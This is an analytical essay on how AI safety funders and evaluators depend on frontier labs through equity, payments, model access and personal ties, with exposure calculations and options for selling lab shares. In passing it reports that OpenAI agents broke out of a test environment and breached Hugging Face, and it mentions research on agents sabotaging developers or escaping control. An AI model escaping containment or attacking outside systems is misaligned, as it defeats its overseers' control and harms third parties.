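# Reducing AI safety funders' and organizations' dependence on frontier labs

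## How AI safety work came to rest on lab money and access

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because its makers lose control of it. Much of the field depends on the companies whose products it studies, the frontier labs that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people who fund safety work own shares in a lab. Some safety organizations take lab money, and an organization that wants to examine a model before its release needs the lab to give it access.

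Some AI safety nonprofits research how to make models behave as intended, some advise governments, and some campaign for tighter rules. Evaluators are outside organizations that test a lab's models or review its claims about their safety. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studies AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

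The biggest grantmaker in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes.

### Four kinds of tie

These organizations connect to the labs through ownership, payment, access and people.

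Ownership means lab equity, either shares in a frontier lab or rights to receive them. Moskovitz and Tuna are the obvious example. Coacci reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that reinvests the returns. Their foundation is also the largest backer of the grantmaker that funds much of the field. Because a nonprofit holds the shares, the couple doesn't profit personally, but a finding that lowers Anthropic's value still leaves less money for charity.

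Labs and their staff also pay safety organizations directly, through gifts or contracts. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what AI models can do, accepts money from large labs. (Transformer covers AI, and its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Apollo Research, an evaluator, defends such payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that outside testers deserve fair pay for their work and pointing to larger, older industries as the model.

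Access means anything a lab gives outsiders to work with, such as models, free usage, internal documents, staff time or a desk. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October 2026 and gave them company equipment and internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. People in the field call outsiders who work this way embedded evaluators.

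Personal ties also connect safety funders and labs. Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 and led its team on the big questions about AI risk, then left for Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave his reasons for the move and worries about it, including that a lab job can restrict what a person says in public and that lab shares can make a person less willing to push for things that would hurt the company. People also move in the other direction, and people on the two sides marry and share houses.

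A funder or organization depends on a lab when losing its tie to that lab would seriously harm it. A lab's small gift to a rich foundation may therefore not create dependence, while free use of a model may make an organization heavily dependent.

### From the 2017 grant to the 2026 listing

Early on, safety funders gave money to the labs. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, and only secondarily from OpenAI's use of the money.

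The same document disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the text before publication. The grant therefore combined payment, access and personal relationships, but not equity.

Four years later, two of the field's important donors acquired equity in a company that the field would have to judge. Anthropic, the new company run by Dario and Daniela Amodei, announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety, led the round, and Moskovitz took part.

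Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, as it began handling more money from outside donors. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025, and it turned its program areas into funds that outsiders can join. The change could make the grantmaker less reliant on the fortune of the couple behind Good Ventures. It could also bring in more lab money, since, as Transformer pointed out, such funds might appeal to newly rich lab employees with little free time. Karnofsky, meanwhile, had married Daniela Amodei and gone to work at Anthropic.

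Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the sum raised at $81.3 billion. A private sale at the same price, to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, which valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

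In February of the same year investors had valued the company at $380 billion, so the holdings of early shareholders and employees multiplied within months. Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If even a modest part of that goes to AI safety, the flow of money in 2017 will have reversed, and fortunes made at a lab will pay for checking on labs. The size of those fortunes is uncertain. About a quarter of a trillion dollars of market value came and went between the opening price and the close, and Constantin notes that a research firm, New Constructs, had suggested in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

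### Why safety organizations want the ties

The people involved had reasons for their decisions, and most of those reasons still hold.

Safety researchers depend on labs most plainly for information, because labs keep much of what matters about their models private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company says it gives evaluators deep access so that they can report on what the public cannot see. An evaluator without such access can test released models but learns little about how the lab trains them or uses them internally.

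Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI mainly to gain influence, because it thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if powerful AI came early. It sensibly planned to judge the partnership by whether it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. But labs can also influence the people who try to influence them. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has argued for getting companies to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Transformer reports that critics see this as motivated reasoning. A supporter would answer that these are the measures companies will adopt. Both may be right, and it is hard to tell from outside whether someone has learned how labs work or has come to share a lab's interests.

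Safety organizations also compete with labs for talent. Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that assessing a lab's safety arguments takes people who understand how labs train their models, whom the labs also want to hire. METR has to pay enough to compete, and Barnes says fundraising partly limits its recruitment while pay at AI companies is soaring. Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite taking seriously the concern that it already absorbs too much of the safety community's talent, which risks groupthink and could leave fewer people willing to criticize the company.

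The remaining problem is money, too much of which comes from Coefficient Giving, by its own account. Lab employees are an obvious source of more. Karnofsky, who led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, observed that many of the company's employees move in AI safety circles and could become major donors to nonprofits that might review it. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that wanted to both accept these donations and review Anthropic would have to choose one or find a way to keep its donors away from the reviews.

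### Independence, actual and perceived

An organization is independent, in the sense used here, if it can reach and publish conclusions that hurt a lab without serious harm to itself. The day before Anthropic's listing, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". A safety organization is dependent if signing that statement, had it agreed, would have left it unable to pay its staff or do its work a year later, even if no one at the lab has ever asked it to keep quiet.

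Perceived independence is whether outsiders believe that an organization has that ability. Actual and perceived independence often differ. METR accepts no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. Yet Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider some existing evaluation groups too close to the top companies. Critics had singled out people at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI was the spouse of Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no lab funding and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others in the field told Curi that it has always been small and close-knit, and that people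 from the labs are well placed to judge what models can do.

That defense is a fair response to accusations of bad faith, but the stronger criticism doesn't assume bad faith. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credits METR with candor for disclosing that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works out of a research center it shares with some lab staff. Gyges then applies accounting standards, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest, and concludes that METR would probably have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Personal integrity at METR would not resolve this second objection, because it concerns actual independence.

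An organization that takes no cash from labs can also appear independent while relying on a lab for the means to do its work. METR uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which labs meter use of their models, and Barnes has named free model access as a conflicting incentive. If a lab cut off that access, METR would lose much of what it needs to do its research.

Evaluators' reliance on lab access makes it more important that they appear independent. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings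 relied on the redacted evidence. This protects readers, but they still have to take the conclusions on trust, and their trust depends on whether they think METR would have reported bad news. Labs and officials were also deciding in autumn 2026 who would serve as outside evaluators, and a group they regarded as compromised might lose the job to a contractor with fewer ties to labs and less understanding of the models.

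A foundation or nonprofit board that wants to loosen its ties to labs has to weigh how much independence each measure would restore against how much access and influence it would give up. METR, for example, turns down gifts from labs and their employees. This removes one means of pressure, but METR loses donations it could have spent on hiring, and it still has free tokens and desks at Anthropic. If METR gave those up too, Anthropic would have very little left to threaten it with, but METR would know only about as much about what goes on inside Anthropic as any other member of the public.

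## Measuring how dependent a funder or organization is

A board that wants to depend less on labs should first inventory the money, access and people it relies on. For each item, it should record who supplies it, who could withdraw it and how long finding a replacement would take. A list of donors isn't enough, because it would omit support such as the free tokens METR receives.

### Taking the inventory

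The entry for each funder needs the size of its contribution, the date its commitment ends and the source of the funder's own money. That source can be hard to find out. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Tuna and Moskovitz have not publicly named the nonprofit that now holds their Anthropic stake, so a grantee has to ask to learn whether its money comes from that stake.

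The board should also separate money it has from money it expects. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so a nonprofit in talks with friendly employees may have nothing to budget yet. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares, according to Pollard, so a nonprofit that thinks it accepts money only from individuals may have the company as a donor too.

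The main question about access is whether the supplier can withdraw it at will. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable rule. A resource counts as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls it for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw it at its discretion. By this rule, a foundation's grant belongs to the evaluator, but a company's credits (free allowances for using its models or computers) belong to the evaluator only in part. The paper also considers time limits, renewal terms, restrictions on use and conditions on publishing. It applies this framework to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and finds that all of them relied on resources that would expire. One of them, IrokoBench, which tests models in African languages, got its computing from five providers and had to apply to each separately.

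The inventory of people should include staff and board members who own lab shares, used to work at a lab or have a partner who works at one. It should also include specialists whom a lab might hire away. If a lab recruits two of an evaluator's five experts, the evaluator loses expertise it needs, whatever the lab's motive. Foundations should also list their advisers, since a foundation that owns no lab shares can still rely on lab staff for technical advice, as Open Philanthropy did in 2017.

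### Calculating look-through exposure

Once the inventory is done, the board can calculate its look-through exposure, meaning the share of its budget that rests on a lab's fortunes when it counts where its funders get their own money. For each funder, multiply its share of the budget by the share of its money that rests on the lab, then add up the results:

*look-through exposure = sum over all funders of (share of the budget) × (share of that funder's money resting on the lab)*

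A hypothetical nonprofit gets 60 percent of its budget from a foundation that holds half its assets in a lab's shares, 20 percent from the lab's employees and 20 percent from a government. If the employees' giving depends entirely on the lab and the government's doesn't depend on it at all, the nonprofit's exposure to the lab is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, or 50 percent.

If the lab's shares lose half their value and funders cut in proportion, the foundation gives $4.5 million instead of $6 million and the employees give $1 million instead of $2 million. The budget falls by 25 percent, which is the exposure multiplied by the fall in the share price. The same arithmetic works for the alternatives open to the nonprofit and its foundation:

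| Choice | Budget | Look-through exposure | Budget if the lab's shares halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $10 million | 50% | $7.5 million |
| Nonprofit refuses employees' gifts | $8 million | 37.5% | $6.5 million |
| Nonprofit replaces employees' gifts with government money | $10 million | 30% | $8.5 million |
| Foundation sells its lab shares | $10 million | 20% | $9 million |

Refusing the employees' gifts lowers the exposure less than one might expect, because the foundation's money now makes up three quarters of a smaller budget. It also immediately cuts the nonprofit's budget by 20 percent. Refusal leaves the nonprofit worse off if the crash comes, with $6.5 million instead of $7.5 million. The benefit of refusing is that the employees can no longer influence the nonprofit by threatening to stop giving.

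The foundation's sale of its shares would help the nonprofit much more and cost the nonprofit nothing, but the nonprofit can only ask the foundation to sell. The foundation would also give up any later rise in the shares' value, and some of that gain might have gone to the nonprofit.

Money often passes through more than one funder before it reaches a nonprofit. If a nonprofit's funder is a grantmaker with several donors of its own, the board has to work out that funder's exposure first. A fund that gets 30 percent of its money from lab employees and 70 percent from the foundation in the example has an exposure of 65 percent, and so does a nonprofit funded entirely by it.

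### How well the assumptions hold up

Recent falls in AI shares suggest that it is realistic to assume shares might halve. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 47.5 percent of its value between 6 October and 20 November 2026 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's shares lost more than 9 percent the day after their debut (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut*) and were below their listing price by 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

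The assumption that funders cut grants in proportion to their losses is shakier. In the first half of 2022, a falling stock market reduced Open Philanthropy's available assets by about 40 percent. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help the world's poor. It gave $350 million instead, which was 30 percent less than planned but more than the $300 million it gave the year before. The cut was not deeper partly because GiveWell had found more good opportunities than expected.

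Berger and Favaloro also give a reason why some grantees should lose more than others when Open Philanthropy has less money. It ranks possible grants by cost-effectiveness and funds those above a cutoff, which rises when its budget shrinks. Many grants for mosquito nets sit close to the cutoff, because the next million nets do almost as much good as the last million, so a small rise rules out a lot of them. Research grants vary far more in cost-effectiveness, and most are well above or well below the cutoff, so a small rise affects few of them. By this reasoning, research and advocacy should lose less than their proportional share. Berger and Favaloro were writing about global health and wellbeing, but AI safety nonprofits also do mostly research and advocacy, so they are probably protected to some extent too.

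Open Philanthropy's total grants rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. But it had aimed to roughly double the 2021 figure, so it fell short by something like $150 million, which cut into growth that people had been counting on. GiveWell had built up a pipeline of about $750 million of projects, didn't have enough income to fund them all, and said it would likely raise its funding threshold from six to ten times as cost-effective as handing out cash. A nonprofit should therefore run the exposure calculation on the budget it plans to hire for, as well as on its current one.

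The simple calculation can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that only the lab's shares fall. Todd (2024) points out in *AI stocks could crash* that AI shares will most likely crash when other investments are falling too. While Nvidia lost nearly half its value in autumn 2026, the Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent. If the other half of the invented foundation's assets fell that much while its lab shares halved, the nonprofit's budget would drop by about 30 percent instead of 25.

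A board should calculate its organization's dependence on the particular lab it studies separately from its dependence on AI companies as a group. A foundation that swaps Anthropic shares for Nvidia shares removes a conflict of interest over Anthropic but does little to steady its grantees' income, because Nvidia's value also depends on the AI industry.

### Losing a funder, losing access

Exposure is a poor guide to what a single damaging report would cost. If the invented nonprofit published something that knocked 10 percent off the lab's shares, it would lose about 5 percent of its budget, which it could survive. It would lose 20 percent if the report annoyed the lab's employees so much that they stopped giving, and 60 percent if the foundation stopped funding it. People worried about their budget will therefore worry much more about losing the funder than about the share price.

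The board should calculate how long the organization would last without its largest funder. Suppose the invented nonprofit holds reserves equal to six months of spending. Without the foundation, it would have to cover 60 percent of its costs from those reserves, which would last ten months. If the inventory estimates that finding a replacement would take a year, the nonprofit fails the test by two months. It can build up its reserves or decide in advance what it would cut. The test matters just as much when the largest funder owns no lab shares. An organization that depends entirely on one such foundation has a look-through exposure of zero, but it would still close if the foundation withdrew, which might happen because the foundation's president is close to a lab's founders.

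AI safety organizations have already lost a large funder. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund. Grantees lost money they were expecting, and some also faced demands to return money they had received. Transformer reports the argument that gifts of Anthropic shares are safer from such demands, since employees earned the shares legitimately and nobody would claw the gifts back even if the whole industry failed. That seems right, so a nonprofit can safely build reserves from such gifts, but it could still lose the gifts it expects next year.

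The board should run a similar test for access by asking which projects could continue if a lab cut the organization off. A group that campaigns for legislation would lose almost nothing. An organization that tests released models could keep paying for them like any other customer, unless the lab closed its account. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that works on unreleased models or internal documents would have to stop that work. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. The few with better access depended on the companies' goodwill for it.

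The African projects give some idea of what a high rating for independence requires. Adan and colleagues never rated independence higher than partial where local teams designed the tests but outsiders controlled the computing and the models. Two projects were rated high. Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study in Uganda used about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. SAfriSenti, a South African project, used university hardware and some rented cloud computing, and volunteers labelled its data. Adan and colleagues concede that the result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Both projects were also small, and 20 hours of computing would allow little research into whether a frontier model might sabotage its developer's work.

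None of the twelve projects had documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to an unreleased version, so their findings came too late to affect a release decision. Many organizations that run the test will likewise find that they could still do useful work without the lab's help, but later and with less information.

### Money for scrutiny and the price of lab shares

Exposure also matters for the field as a whole. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the labs' valuations. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two outside groups that investigated was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.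 The next wave of philanthropic money will come largely from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fall, the article argues, there will be less money for auditing AI at a time when there is more reason to audit it.

The amount these donors could give depends heavily on share prices. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10 percent a year would provide $37 billion across all causes, or $18.5 billion if valuations halved. Ransohoff thought annual giving might approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

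Redwood is an awkward example, though, because Coefficient Giving's money has so far come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. The article's claim is really a prediction about the next few years. Experience in 2022 also suggests that a large funder can keep grants up for a while when its assets fall, and a nonprofit that has already received the money for a multi-year grant would not be affected by a crash immediately.

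Todd also argues that a crash might come when there is less to worry about. If shares fall because AI is progressing more slowly than investors expected, the danger is probably receding too, and donors who hold AI shares will have the most money when the danger is greatest. Investing on this principle is called mission hedging.

The mission-hedging reply works for only one kind of crash, and nobody knows in advance which kind will happen. Todd accepts that the shares could crash while models keep improving, for example because businesses adopt them slowly or interest rates rise. A serious accident could also bring the shares down, and funders would then have less money just when more scrutiny was needed.

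A crash could even be the best opportunity that organizations campaigning against the labs ever get. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that executives short of money would struggle to resist new restrictions and that journalists would turn on companies they used to admire. If so, campaigners who rely on lab-derived money would run short at the worst time. But the essay also predicts that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, and commenters pointed out that the labs could cut back on training, benefit from cheaper computing or turn to rich backers. I would put more weight on the accident case, because the public would then want answers and need someone with the staff to find them.

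### Checking again later

An organization's exposure can change without any decision by its board. If the lab's shares doubled and funders gave in proportion, the invented nonprofit's budget would grow from $10 million to $15 million and its exposure would rise from 50 to 67 percent. Exposure is therefore highest at the top of a boom, when an organization is most tempted to hire. Exposure needs to be recounted at least once a year, and it also makes sense to recount after a large move in the share price or when the lab's employees become free to sell their shares.

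Checking whether lab money has captured the field is harder, because capture means that organizations have lost the ability to reach unwelcome conclusions, and nobody can read that off a budget. In early 2026 a critic of the expected flow of Anthropic money made some forecasts that others could check. If the critic is right, then within five years:

- money derived from Anthropic shares will dominate the funding of AI safety nonprofits, with a share above about 40 percent;
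- organizations that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will have grown more slowly than the field;
- METR's budget will have grown more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The critic also said the theory would be refuted if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and these organizations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

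The critic deserves credit for making forecasts that could be proved wrong, but they are weak tests, as the critic admits. The critic had no figure for the current share, so nobody can say how far 40 percent is from today's level. Both thresholds could also be met at once, with Anthropic money supplying 45 percent of the funding and sources outside the industry 55 percent. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants, can hide where a gift came from. A share of funding also measures only exposure, since a field could get half its money from Anthropic's employees and still criticize the company freely, or get a tenth and keep quiet.

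The forecast about METR is a weak test of whether anyone has captured other evaluators. If lab employees become the field's main donors, METR will probably grow more slowly than evaluators that accept their money, because it turns those donations down. Groups that call for binding limits might also grow slowly because funders doubt their work. Whether Anthropic faces binding constraints depends mostly on legislators.

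Five years is also a long time for a board to wait. It can learn more, and sooner, from the organization's records of which findings unfavorable to a lab it published, which projects it dropped or softened and why, and whether any funder or lab changed its behavior afterwards. If an organization with high exposure has published nothing unwelcome to its funders' lab in two years, its board should find out why. The reason may be innocent, such as a research program that has little to do with that lab.

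## Selling, transferring or keeping a funder's shares in a lab

When a nonprofit's budget depends on a lab's share price, usually only its funder can change that, because the funder owns the shares. The funder can sell them all at once, sell them on a fixed schedule, give a manager sole control of them, move them into a nonprofit, or keep them and spend the gains on safety work. These options differ mainly in who would still gain if the lab's value rose.

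### The five options

A funder that sells its shares immediately invests the money elsewhere and gives up any later growth in their value. The funder and its grantees then no longer gain when the lab does, unless the new investments include the lab, as a fund tracking the whole American stock market may. The funder may also need the lab's consent to sell. According to Forge's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warned before it listed that any sale or transfer of its shares without its approval would be void, so a funder that wanted to sell in 2025 to reduce its dependence on Anthropic needed the company's approval.

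Donors who intend to give the money away can save tax by giving the shares to a foundation and letting it sell them. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, shows that it sold publicly traded securities for $2.01 billion that had cost it $235 million. It owed $25.8 million in tax on its investment income, a rate of 1.39 percent. A person with the same gain would normally have owed more than $350 million in federal tax.

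Selling on a fixed schedule means deciding in advance how many shares to sell and on which dates, then giving a broker those instructions. The funder keeps a financial interest in the lab, but it shrinks with each sale. The schedule also stops the funder from choosing when to sell based on information the public doesn't have. Safety funders can get such information because their grantees may test unreleased models, and Moskovitz was a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. A holder who sells after hearing confidential bad news may break insider trading law. The schedule fails if the funder abandons it when the price is rising, so the funder's board should let only directors without ties to the lab change it.

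A funder can instead put the shares in a blind trust, which means signing them over to an outside manager and giving up the right to instruct the manager or hear about trades. The funder still gains when the lab does for as long as the manager keeps the shares. It also knows that it handed over a large holding in one lab, so it will know that it may still have a stake there until it learns that the manager has sold. For this reason, American ethics rules for federal officials treat the original holdings as a conflict until the trustee disposes of them. A blind trust stops a funder from trading on what its grantees tell it, but it removes the funder's interest in the lab only if the manager is required to sell by a set date.

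Giving the shares to a nonprofit is irrevocable, and it passes the financial interest in the lab from the owner to the nonprofit and everyone it pays. American law can bar a private foundation from keeping a large stake in a business, and it allows the foundation five years to dispose of excess holdings it receives as gifts. But foundations don't have to report a stake of 2 percent or less, so the law would rarely force one to sell its shares in a company as big as a frontier lab.

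An owner who keeps the shares and promises to spend the gains on safety still gets richer when the lab does. Safety work benefits only if the owner keeps the promise and can find a buyer for the shares.

### What Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer changed

Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from the day Anthropic listed, in which their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they had moved the shares so that they would not personally profit from selling them.

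The transfer achieved what Levine described, because the couple can no longer sell the shares and keep the money. It changed less than it would have for most investors, since the couple already planned to give away the vast majority of their fortune. Most of the gain would probably have gone to charity anyway, but now they can't change their minds.

If the nonprofit spends its returns on the causes the couple already support, their grant budget depends on Anthropic's share price as much as before. The transfer also did little to achieve Tuna's second aim, because the couple haven't named the nonprofit. Outsiders therefore can't check who controls the shares, whether it has sold any or which organizations it pays.

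The stake doesn't seem to have kept Moskovitz quiet. He told the Times in a statement that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. Following that advice would lower the value of the shares. But Moskovitz has no funder to fear, so his frankness is weak evidence about how freely the people he funds can speak.

### How much the stake grew

Anthropic issued a great many new shares after early 2025, so each older share is now a smaller part of the company (dilution). The stake's current value therefore depends on the price per share, not on the value of the whole company.

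Forge lists the prices that investors paid in each private funding round. In March 2025 new investors paid $56.09 a share, so $500 million would have been about 8.9 million shares, or 0.8 percent of the company. Anthropic later split its shares, replacing each old one with several new ones. The number of shares before and after its listing implies a ratio of about ten to one, so the listing price of $83 corresponds to roughly $830 for an old share. If the $500 million estimate dates from March 2025 and the nonprofit sold nothing, the stake grew like this:

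| Date | Anthropic's value | Price per old share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $56.09 | $0.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $140.97 | $1.3 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $259.14 | $2.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $589.01 | $5.3 billion |
| Listing, November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | about $830 | $7.4 billion |

The company's value rose about 24-fold, but the share price rose only about 15-fold. Ignoring dilution would put the stake at $12 billion at the listing, nearly $5 billion too much. Using the share price also avoids having to choose between conflicting valuations of the company. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a figure some $450 billion lower than ABC News did for the same closing price, probably because the two count shares differently.

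The calculation depends most on the date of the estimate. Forbes published the figure in November 2025 without saying what date it applied to. If it reflected the September 2025 price, the couple had far fewer shares, and their stake was worth about $2.9 billion at the listing.

### The claim that the stake dominates Good Ventures

On 14 September 2026 a critic posting on X as kevinnbass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put the shares into Good Ventures, that they had grown in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. The critic concluded that METR could not be independent, because many of the organizations that fund it would fail if Anthropic did.

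The $7.7 billion figure looks too high. The latest price on that date, from May, gives $5.3 billion. Multiplying $500 million by the growth in the whole company's value gives $7.8 billion, so the critic probably forgot to account for dilution.

The latest tax return on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, so it doesn't show where the Anthropic shares went. It lists total assets of $7.94 billion. The first return that could list the shares is the one for the year to June 2025.

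Even if Good Ventures holds the shares, they probably weren't most of its portfolio in September 2026. The foundation owned $7.94 billion of other assets in June 2024, and Forbes valued it at about $10 billion in November 2025. If that figure included the Anthropic shares at their September 2025 price, its other assets were worth $8.7 billion. The stake would then have been about 38 percent of the portfolio in September 2026, unless the other assets had changed much in value. By the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, it would have been about half, so the claim that the shares were most of the portfolio was more plausible by then.

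The critic's claim that the funders would collapse along with Anthropic is weaker. Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, separate from the foundation's money. Anthropic shares, valued at the listing price, were about 26 percent of the money the couple could give, counting that fortune, the foundation's money and the shares themselves. A grantee that relied on the couple entirely would have the same look-through exposure. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the couple would be roughly as rich as they were in late 2025, when they were already among the largest donors in the world. Their exposure is still large, and critics can reasonably ask about it, but the couple could pay for AI safety without Anthropic.

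### What an early sale would have cost

If the couple had sold in March 2025 for $500 million, they would have given up shares worth $7.4 billion at the listing. The difference is $6.9 billion, less whatever the $500 million had earned elsewhere. Coacci reports that they gave away more than $600 million in 2025 across all causes, so the difference equals about eleven years of giving at that rate. Using the later date for the estimate, it would be about $2.4 billion, or four years of giving.

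If the nonprofit had been able to sell the shares on a schedule, a quarter at each of the four funding rounds from March 2025 to May 2026, it would have raised $2.3 billion. That is more than four times what an immediate sale would have raised, but less than a third of what the shares were worth at the listing. By May 2026 it would have had no stake in Anthropic.

At least one large holder sold early. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold nearly 30 million old Anthropic shares for $884 million in early 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Those shares would have been worth about $24 billion at the listing price.

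In hindsight, these sums make the decisions look worse than they were. Professional investors were buying at $56.09 in March 2025, and a seller at that price had no reason to think it too low. A funder choosing today doesn't know whether Anthropic's shares will rise or fall by half. The $7.4 billion is also unrealized. The stake is about 89 million shares after the split, so it loses about $89 million for each dollar the price drops, and the shares had fallen below $83 within a week of the listing.

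A funder could limit its shares in a lab to, say, 10 percent of its assets and sell the excess. For the couple, with some $21 billion in other wealth, that would mean keeping about $2.8 billion of Anthropic shares and selling about $4.6 billion. A total loss on their Anthropic shares would then reduce their giving by a tenth instead of a quarter. This would not satisfy a critic who thinks a funder of evaluators should own nothing in the companies they evaluate. But Anthropic's fortunes would have only a minor effect on the budget, and most of the gain would become money for grants.

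### Tallinn's policy of investing and giving

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, describes his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his investment makes little difference to whether a lab exists, and that he gives more as he gets richer. He also makes the mission-hedging argument that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly.

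In an online exchange, a critic told Tallinn that people can reasonably take an investment in a lab as an endorsement, and that the investor may then find it socially harder to criticize the lab in public. The critic argued that funding from two well-known safety donors had helped Anthropic, a new competitor, get started and keep the safety community's support. The critic also wondered whether the safety work that Tallinn's money paid for had made up for the extra competition.

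Tallinn agreed with much of this. He said he had hesitated to invest because he worried about signalling approval, and had discussed the decision with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent pessimists about AI. He said another potential investor had stayed out largely because of the same worry. Investors who cared about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, he said, though he wasn't sure. But he thought the company would have raised an equivalent sum without him, perhaps at a better price. He didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he added that a difference might still emerge.

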